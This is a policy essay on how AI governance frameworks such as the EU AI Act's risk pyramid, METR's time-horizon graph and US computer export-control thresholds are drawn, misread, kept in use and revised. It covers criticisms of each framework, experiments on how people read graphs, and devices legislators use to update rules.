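The European Commission explains the EU's AI Act with a four-band pyramid, with unacceptable risk at the tip, followed by high risk, limited risk and, at the base, minimal risk. The Commission published the pyramid with the proposed law and kept it on its website after the law passed.

The EU AI Act's risk pyramid can be read as showing how many AI systems fall into each category, as well as how the categories rank. If its four bands are equally tall, their areas imply that about 6% of AI systems are banned, 19% are high-risk, 31% are limited-risk and 44% are minimal-risk, but the pyramid isn't drawn to scale. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German institute that helps companies use AI, sorted 106 business systems under the draft law. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk,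 and could not classify the other 40%. Most systems probably do face few duties, as the pyramid suggests, but it has no band for systems that experts cannot classify.

A pyramid also suggests that each system belongs on only one level. *The EU AI Act Footnotes (1)* (2023), a blog post, pointed out that this is wrong, because only the banned practices form a separate category. Modulos' *EU AI Act risk categories explained* (2026) describes the law as four separate checks whose duties add up: banned practices, high-risk uses, transparency and general-purpose models. Modulos sells help with compliance, so it has a reason to make the law sound hard, but the description is accurate. If a company uses a chatbot to interview job applicants, for example, it is using AI for recruitment, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company also has to make sure that applicants know they are talking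 to a machine, and the developer of the underlying model has duties of its own.

Gil Gasiola gives the fullest criticism in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, arguing that the picture "oversimplifies and distorts" the law. Gasiola does not think limited risk is a level, because its transparency duties apply alongside those of the other levels. The pyramid also omits a level that the law contains. A system used in a sensitive area, such as university admissions, can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks that forms are complete. Its provider still has to document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. These duties fall between those of the minimal band, which has almost none, and those of the high-risk band.

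Gasiola's replacement is a decision diagram made up of yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the practice on the list of banned ones, and if so, does an exception apply?
2. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check?
3. Does anyone intend to use it in one of the listed sensitive areas?
4. If so, does it pose a significant risk?

A company that answers these questions in order should arrive at the right set of rules, which the pyramid can't guarantee. But the diagram of questions would be hard to remember, and a minister could not explain it from a slide in a minute. The pyramid correctly shows that the law is strict about a few things and relaxed about most, which may be all that a member of the public needs to know. It becomes a problem when a company uses it to find out what the law requires.

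General-purpose models do not appear on the EU AI Act's risk pyramid. Its bands mostly sort uses, and a general-purpose model can have thousands of them. Legislators added these models to the law during the negotiations, and *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the new category inconsistent with a risk-based approach. The stricter duties for such models depend on "systemic risk", which Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes as a flexible but uncertain legal category. A policymaker who learned the law from the pyramid would not know that the law has special rules for the models behind ChatGPT.

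### METR's time-horizon graph

The best-known picture of AI progress is a graph by METR, with the release dates of models along the bottom and their "time horizons" up the side. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the team works it out. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of very slow ones). Then it runs the AI model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. A common form of this curve is:

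chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. If *k* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds at about 80% of tasks that take a person 7 hours, and at about 20% of tasks that take 100 hours.

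METR's first version, in March 2025, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons doubled every seven months, according to a review of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. At that rate, the best model would have reached about six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours that month, doubling about every 3.6 months.

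Two estimates from early 2026 show how much a model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning problems, put the same model at about 38 hours.

| Estimate | Best model's horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time |
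|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | About 50 minutes | | 7 months |
| METR's estimate in March 2026, from Cotra | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | About 38 hours | 22 to 62 hours | 4.8 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | | About 3.6 months |

People usually see the graph with a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two takes up as much space as the step from 16 to 32. Something that doubles at a steady rate becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend with a ruler. Starting from 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks, while a doubling time of seven months leads to about 89 hours, or a little over two weeks. On a logarithmic graph the two lines look only modestly different. On an ordinary axis,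 the same data look almost flat for years and then rise steeply, which can make the latest models seem like a sudden break even though the growth rate has changed much less.

The log scale also makes error bars look smaller than they are. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than 12-fold range. At the latest pace, models take about 13 months to improve that much. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them, and because the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. In May 2026 METR added a notice to the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

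METR's remedy was to add harder tasks, in January and again in November. This was necessary, but it means that the points on the graph do not all come from the same test. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post about the January revision, describes how adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones raised the estimated growth rate from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and suggests that the slope of METR's graph is more reliable than the individual points. METR had ignored people's failed attempts at its tasks, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts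 a line on a logarithmic graph up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and therefore how fast AI is improving. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check this.

### What the graph leaves out

METR spends much of its page correcting misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours, since the tasks are mostly about software and have clear criteria for success. METR compares its human testers to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and someone experienced with it would be faster.

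Even "half the time" is easy to misunderstand. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a manager who assumed a second attempt would probably fix a failure would often be wrong.

Headlines leave out most of this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the week to a report in The Information. The 27 hours in METR's results are about two thirds of a 40-hour week, and a model with that horizon fails at half of such tasks. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original headline figure was seven. Both articles do mention the weaker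 results on tasks that need judgement. METR staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Whether a 50% success rate is impressive depends on whether someone checks the results. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post on AI critic Gary Marcus's blog, argues that a researcher who reviews everything can keep the successes and throw away the rest, while a company that sends the same system's output straight to customers needs a success rate of 95% to 99.9%, which the graph does not cover.

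The most serious criticism comes from comparing METR's time horizons with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, Naam calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

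That comparison has a weakness, because Naam estimated METR's horizons from Epoch AI's capability index instead of using measured ones. Naam also considers the objection that employees may give AI some tasks that are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. But even a gap a tenth as large would matter to an official estimating how soon AI could replace office workers. METR had already found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

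A trend line is also a claim, separate from the data points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a graph from METR's review of Anthropic, which shows Anthropic's progress speeding up, without its trend lines. dprkay worried that the lines strongly framed data that readers could interpret without them. Lines fitted differently to the same points suggested a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, compared with METR's estimate of 1.9 times. Neither fit is obviously wrong, but a reader who sees only one is unlikely to think of the other.

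### Experiments on reading graphs

People are bad at extending exponential growth by eye. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed volunteers exponential growth as series of numbers and as graphs, and asked them to predict later values. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct one. A logarithmic axis should help, because readers only have to continue a straight line.

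During the COVID-19 pandemic, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans the same death figures on either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. Asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of those who saw the ordinary axis answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The groups also differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred. Semra Sevi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Canada and found that the axis made no difference to support for lockdowns. The evidence that a logarithmic axis confuses readers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes their policy preferences.

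Error bars confuse even specialists. In 2005 Sarah Belia and colleagues asked 473 published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to move two averages, drawn with error bars, until they differed by just enough to be statistically significant, and many got it badly wrong. An official with no training in statistics would probably struggle with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours on a logarithmic scale.

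At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked policymakers and negotiators to estimate how much the world would warm by 2100, then showed them climate models' forecasts in one of three formats resembling the IPCC's. The officials changed their estimates only a little, because they gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They changed them more when the format showed each model's forecast as well as the overall range. Business students given the same exercise changed their estimates more than the officials did, and the format made no difference to them. Students are therefore a poor stand-in for officials, but most research on graphs uses students or the general public.

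The Paris result is some evidence against the fear that one striking picture could panic a government into acting. That could still happen with AI, because climate negotiators had spent years forming their views and most legislators have thought much less about AI. People with weak prior beliefs should change their views more in response to the same graph.

### Influence on record and influence assumed

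The pyramid is the clearest recorded case of a diagram reaching the drafters of an AI law. In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended that governments regulate algorithms according to a five-level pyramid. A study that the European Commission ordered for its work on the AI Act reproduced the German pyramid in full, and the Commission's assessment of the Act's likely effects mentions the five levels. Gasiola concludes that the German version may have inspired the Commission's, though the Commission does not credit it. The drafters therefore had the pyramid in front of them while they wrote, but they might have settled on bands of risk anyway, since EU product-safety law already worked in a similar way.

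After the Commission put the pyramid on its website, legal scholars copied it. Gasiola found that, with few exceptions, the literature used it to explain the law. Officials who consult that literature will probably see the pyramid's four bands before they read the Act itself.

Mahony and Hulme consider the traffic light diagram a key moment in establishing 2 °C as a reference point for international climate debate. The evidence on the burning embers diagram consists of the 2007 dispute over it and its many later uses. Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, found that the diagram remained part of climate debates even after governments had objected to it.

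SAE's chart has had much less visible influence on law. California's testing rules cite the standard behind it. The chart may well have taught officials and journalists the difference between Levels 2 and 3, but that is an assumption.

METR's graph has influenced people who forecast AI. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that much too conservative. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) also used the graph to revise a forecast, in his case because progress had been less dramatic than some arguments had suggested. The graph soon reached the Financial Times, as Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph*, where he argued that it hardly made sense. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR complaining that people were "reading too much into the graph".

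There is less evidence about officials. The International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, drew on METR's measurements in its February 2026 edition. It used the stricter success rate of 80% and reported that AI agents could reliably do software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The best model's horizon at 50% was then about five hours, so the choice of success rate changed the reported figure tenfold. The graph also had an indirect route to the White House through *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, which relied on METR's trend. Vice President JD Vance told a New York Times interviewer in May 2025 that he had read the scenario.

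Policymakers may read about time horizons, but no American or European law on frontier AI uses them. The time horizons of the best models rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours in under two years. That increase did not by itself move any model across the compute thresholds in those laws.

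## Why frameworks persist and how they are revised

Officials often keep using a framework for years after specialists have found fault with it. The usual explanation is lock-in, an idea that economists first applied to keyboards. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout outlived the early typewriters it was designed for because typists had learned it, offices bought machines to suit the typists, and new typists then learned what the offices used. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur showed mathematically how early chance events could lead everyone to adopt one of two technologies, even if the other would have served them better. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are, because competition rarely drives out a bad law and legislators often make laws hard to change on purpose, to bind their successors.

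Applied to frameworks, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adoption makes a shared scheme more valuable, because every new user is one more person who understands it.
2. Laws, contracts and training courses come to refer to the scheme, so replacing it means rewriting them.
3. The people whom the scheme favours defend it.
4. The scheme therefore outlives its fit.

A group can get stuck with a worse scheme because a member that switches alone loses the benefit of sharing one. Suppose 40 countries share a scheme, and each gains 0.1 points of benefit from every other country that uses it, or 3.9 points in all. A new scheme would be 3 points better for anyone who used it. A country that switched alone would gain 3 points and lose 3.9, so it would keep the old scheme. If all 40 switched together, each would be 3 points better off. In general, with *n* users and a benefit *r* from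 each of the others, no country would switch alone unless the improvement were larger than *r*(*n* − 1).

### Limits on exported computers

American controls on computer exports are a good test of the argument, because officials changed the performance limit many times and auditors reviewed most of the changes. Powerful computers can help design weapons, so the United States requires a licence to sell them to certain countries. From 1991, officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from its design without testing it. In 1992, the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as anything above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

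In 1996 the government began sorting countries into four tiers. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had the lowest limits of any tier not under a near-total ban. The table shows the limit at each announcement, and from 1996 onwards it uses the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3. Military buyers had lower limits until 2000.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
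|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit doubled about once a year, mostly because ordinary machines kept catching up with it. By 2004 a typical new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance machine. Officials tried to keep the limit just above the speed of widely available machines. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000.

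That detail comes from *Export Controls* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors found the whole system ineffective because anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster, and people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence. Government and industry experts told them that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" even for single machines, because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved around the computer. The President's report justifying the new limit covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers at or below that speed.

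The auditors had also criticised an earlier increase. The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study that concluded governments could no longer control such machines, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this.

By 2002 the export limit on computer speed still looked like a measure of danger, but it was closer to a forecast of the next year's sales. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, which began with a letter from an industry coalition. The administration had named ten companies that it expected to be selling 32-processor servers of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002, but GAO reported that only Unisys was making them. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. Defense officials said that the market and what the administration thought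 it could control had determined the limit, not the military uses.

The auditors' two main criticisms are in tension. In 2000 they argued that clusters made the limits pointless, and in 2002 that higher limits would save hostile governments from having to build clusters. Both can be true, since a homemade cluster is harder to run than a finished machine. But a policymaker could have used the 2000 report to support abolishing the limits and the 2002 report to support keeping them low.

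By then three reviews in five months, from the auditors, the Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS, had called for an end to MTOPS. A 1997 act of Congress made that difficult. Congress had passed it amid reports that American computers had reached a Chinese weapons institute and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The act used MTOPS, and it required exporters to give notice of sales to Tier 3 countries and the President to justify each new limit. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls but had to keep them because of the act. The Commerce Department told the auditors the next year that only a new statute could replace the metric. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

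The government replaced the metric in 2006 without repealing the act. President Bush used the act's own procedure for changing the limit, notifying Congress of a "new level" of 0.75 weighted teraflops in a letter reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). The act therefore seems to have been less of an obstacle than two administrations had said.

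The new formula counts only arithmetic on long, precise numbers (64 bits or more), which matters most in scientific work:

adjusted peak performance = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which are specialised to work on long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula had overstated the performance of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two and could not distinguish them from vector supercomputers.

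The new formula mostly leaves clusters out. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a cluster on an ordinary office network scores the same as its fastest single machine. In one of the guide's examples, a four-processor machine scores 0.006, and so does a cluster of 1,024 of them. A Cray supercomputer with the same 4,096 processors on its own special network scores 6.4, more than eight times the limit. Officials had sensibly stopped trying to restrict clusters they could not control, but in doing so they conceded the point the auditors had made in 2000. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the official justification incomplete.

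Officials then had to raise the new limit several times to keep up with the market, as they had with the old one, including in Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). In 2023 they raised it from 29 to 70, hoping to leave room for a few years' growth. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) predicted that the increase would not change the number of licence applications. It also cited the 1997 act, which still requires the government to report to Congress before adjusting the "composite theoretical performance level", the official name for the measure the government had stopped using 17 years earlier.

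### What kept the old measure alive

Sharing a scheme did make it more valuable. Supporters of MTOPS argued that it gave everyone a common way to classify computers of any design. The United States also coordinates its limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on which sensitive goods to control. But the United States still raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 while the other members stayed at 28,000. The group agreed to a new limit that December, and three years later its members adopted the new formula unanimously. That was the joint switch that no country in the invented example above would make alone. A forum that meets every year makes lock-in much less likely.

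The measure lasted mainly because it was written into law. Clinton and the Commerce Department both cited the 1997 act as their reason for keeping a measure they no longer defended. The act probably delayed the change by some years, although the 2006 replacement suggests that officials could have adopted a bolder reading of it earlier.

The premise about defenders fits this case badly, because the companies regulated under the scheme were its main opponents. Its defenders were mostly members of Congress who worried about weapons and gained nothing from MTOPS in particular. Industry had a reason not to fight harder, because the government kept raising the limit. Each increase removed the most absurd results, such as licences for office computers, and reduced much of the pressure to replace the measure. This differs from lock-in as David described it, because frequent patches may themselves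 keep a framework in place.

A scheme may also last because it is good enough. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this objection to David in 1990. The best-known evidence that QWERTY was inferior came from a US Navy trial of a rival layout whose inventor, August Dvorak, was serving in the Navy as an expert on such studies. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that lock-in is harmful only if a better alternative was available at the time and worth the cost of switching.

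The old export formula does fairly well by that test, at least at first. The practitioner's guide says it worked effectively for more than a decade. The government had considered alternatives since 1999, such as counting processors, but all had problems of definition or needed even more of the manufacturers' confidential data. The stakes were also modest. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Supporters could reasonably say that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

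But the experts were already calling MTOPS invalid in 2000, and its replacement uses standard industry figures that were available then. MTOPS therefore seems to have lasted until about 2000 because people were satisfied with it, and for another five or six years because of mild lock-in. WHO also dropped its biosafety levels after 37 years, and Britain declined to write SAE's levels into its law on automated vehicles.

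Officials changed the speed threshold seven times in eight years and the unit for measuring speed once in fifteen years. They kept the idea that governments should control individual machines by their speed, even after auditors found that buyers could get round the controls by networking machines together.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Union revised its framework before it became law. The Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use a provider specifies in its instructions and advertising. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, and a spam filter was not. This works for a product with one use, but a model that can rank applicants, write poems and debug code has no single intended purpose, so the draft put almost no duties on its developer. A company that built a recruitment tool from such a model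 would have had to meet all the high-risk duties, including some that depended on training data it had never seen.

Governments noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed that general-purpose systems should not fall under the law merely by being on the market. France took the opposite view when it had the chair in 2022. The member states settled their position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. They agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out how.

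After ChatGPT's release, that delay looked unwise. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers used the models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral, and the talks nearly broke down.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 by dividing general-purpose models into two tiers. Every developer of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. These rules were written so late that a draft from that month, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), still refers to the new articles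 by letters, presumably because they had no place yet in the numbered law. The draft also exempts models from most of the new duties if their weights, architecture and information on use are public under a free licence. The final Act has a similar exemption, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

The negotiators found that intended purpose could not classify the most important AI products of the day, but they kept it as the law's main principle, applied to uses, and added a second principle for models. Political scientists call this layering, and it is a common way to revise a framework because nobody has to give up what they have already won. It was also reasonable in this case, since intended purpose still suits a recruitment tool or a medical device. However, both principles can miss some products, perhaps including companion chatbots, and simple explanations such as the Commission's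 pyramid are no longer accurate.

The Act could also be changed after it became law. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, negotiators agreed on a text on May 6, 2026, and the member states' representatives confirmed it a week later (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the deal would apply the rules for the listed high-risk uses from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028. They were originally due in 2026 and 2027.

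These amendments mostly moved dates and left the categories alone. The Commission had also wanted to drop the duty to register systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the member states put it back in a simpler form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's summary. The negotiators also banned systems that make fake intimate images of people without their consent, a ban that was in none of the institutions' opening positions. Once legislators reopen a law for one purpose, others can seek further changes to it, which may be why governments hesitate to reopen laws.

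### Four ways a framework goes out of date

Sometimes a proxy stops tracking what it is meant to measure. MTOPS counted the low-precision calculations that cheap multimedia chips did in bulk, so those chips scored higher than their usefulness to weapons scientists justified. Officials needed a different measure because MTOPS ranked machines in the wrong order, which a higher limit would not have fixed.

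A scale can also have too few levels at the top. Category 5 on the Saffir–Simpson scale covers every hurricane with sustained winds of 157 miles an hour or more. In 2024 the climate scientists Michael Wehner and James Kossin suggested a hypothetical Category 6, starting at 192 miles an hour, and found that five storms since 2013 would have qualified. This is the easiest kind of problem to fix, since adding a level on top leaves all the earlier ratings valid.

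In other cases, the thing being classified changes. Export rules for "a computer" assumed a single machine, but buyers learned to link a hundred of them. The AI Act classified systems by their intended purpose, but general-purpose models can serve many purposes. Someone then has to choose a new unit of classification, which usually requires legislators to change the law.

Finally, a category can become so broad that it covers everything. In 2006 one American export rule, for countries that the government accused of supporting terrorism, still had a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of the Intel 386, a chip from 1985. Practically every computer on sale exceeded it. When officials introduced the new formula, they kept the limit and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops. They may have wanted to cover every computer in that case, but such a limit is effectively a ban. Fixing it only takes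 a new number.

Training-compute thresholds have two of these problems at once. Some ordinary models exceed the threshold while some dangerous ones fall below it, and changing the threshold can't fix both.

### Devices for revision

Legislators who expect a framework to go out of date can build in a way to change it.

| Device | Who holds the power | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts, EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Compute threshold still 10²⁵ |
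| Yearly review, California's SB 53 | The Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides | First recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
| Reference to a dated edition of a standard | The regulator, by citing a newer edition | California's testing rules for automated cars cite an old edition of SAE's levels |
| Reference to the latest edition | The body that writes the standard | Not open to US federal agencies |
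| Sunset clause | The legislature, by renewing the law or letting it lapse | US export law lapsed in 1994 and 2001, but the controls continued |
| Principles in place of detailed rules | Regulators and courts, case by case | Britain's scheme for automated vehicles, not yet fully in force |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under powers in an existing law. The AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to change the compute threshold, add other indicators of systemic risk, and amend the list of high-risk uses. Parliament or the member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states refuse.

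These powers can correct a badly chosen number, and they may help when a proxy becomes less accurate, because the Commission can add benchmarks to the compute test. They are much less useful when the thing being regulated changes form. The Commission can add a high-risk use only within the eight areas already on the list, such as education, employment and policing. Companion chatbots seem to fit none of these areas, so classifying them as high-risk would probably take another law.

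California's mechanism is weaker still, because the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature. Each year it must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

If a statute refers to the latest edition of SAE's levels, SAE can change the law by revising its document, and its committee includes many people from the car industry. American federal agencies therefore have to cite a particular edition, and later revisions don't count until an agency adopts them. This keeps officials in control, but the rules fall behind unless someone updates them. Rules that cite an older edition of SAE's levels, for example, still use names that SAE has dropped.

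A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date, which is meant to make legislators reconsider it. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the computer limits, had one. The Act lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, and both times the President kept the licensing rules in force under emergency powers. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. The clause did not force a decision, because nobody wanted the controls to end overnight and they could continue without a vote.

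### Flexibility, certainty and capture

Principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" go out of date more slowly than specific numbers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares such principles with detailed rules. Rules tell developers exactly what to do and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they leave developers less certain of what is required and cost regulators more to enforce. The paper recommends starting with principles, closely overseeing how companies comply, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

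Schuett and colleagues base their advice partly on the assumptions that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. If both are true, a company can interpret a vague principle to suit itself, and the regulator may be unable to say why it is wrong. Schuett and colleagues argue that judging a company's practice is easier than writing a detailed rule for it. This is probably right, but only if the regulator has staff able to judge. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, found that most of the five AI proposals they compared depend on such staff, so hiring them is a fairly safe first step for a government that has not chosen its framework.

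Companies often prefer certainty to flexibility, even when flexibility might favour them. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have tied the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to a decision that the supporting standards were ready. MLex's *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* reported that the member states replaced that trigger with fixed dates. A fixed date may arrive before the standards are ready, but companies can plan for it, and nobody can lobby the Commission every few months to delay the decision.

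The export limits show what can happen without that protection. The President could change the limits by sending Congress a report, and all seven changes between 1994 and 2002 were increases. Industry had a strong interest in each increase and supplied much of the information behind it, while the people a bad decision might have harmed had no equivalent lobby. The Commerce Department did not do its own formal market study before the 2002 increase, because industry had made its case informally.

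Capture does not fully explain the increases, because computers were also getting faster and a limit fixed at 195 MTOPS would have made no sense. But a limit that can only go up is a poor model for AI, where a threshold may need to come down as algorithms improve. A lower threshold brings new companies under the law, and they will object much more loudly than companies released by a higher threshold.

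The duty to give reasons was a partial safeguard. The auditors repeatedly found the President's justifications inadequate, but the duty did create a public record of their faults. In 2002 the auditors suggested that Congress consider making the executive complete the assessments required by law before it could change the limit again. The 2006 change introduced a new formula as well as a new limit, and the report supporting it still did not fully cover the three subjects the act required.
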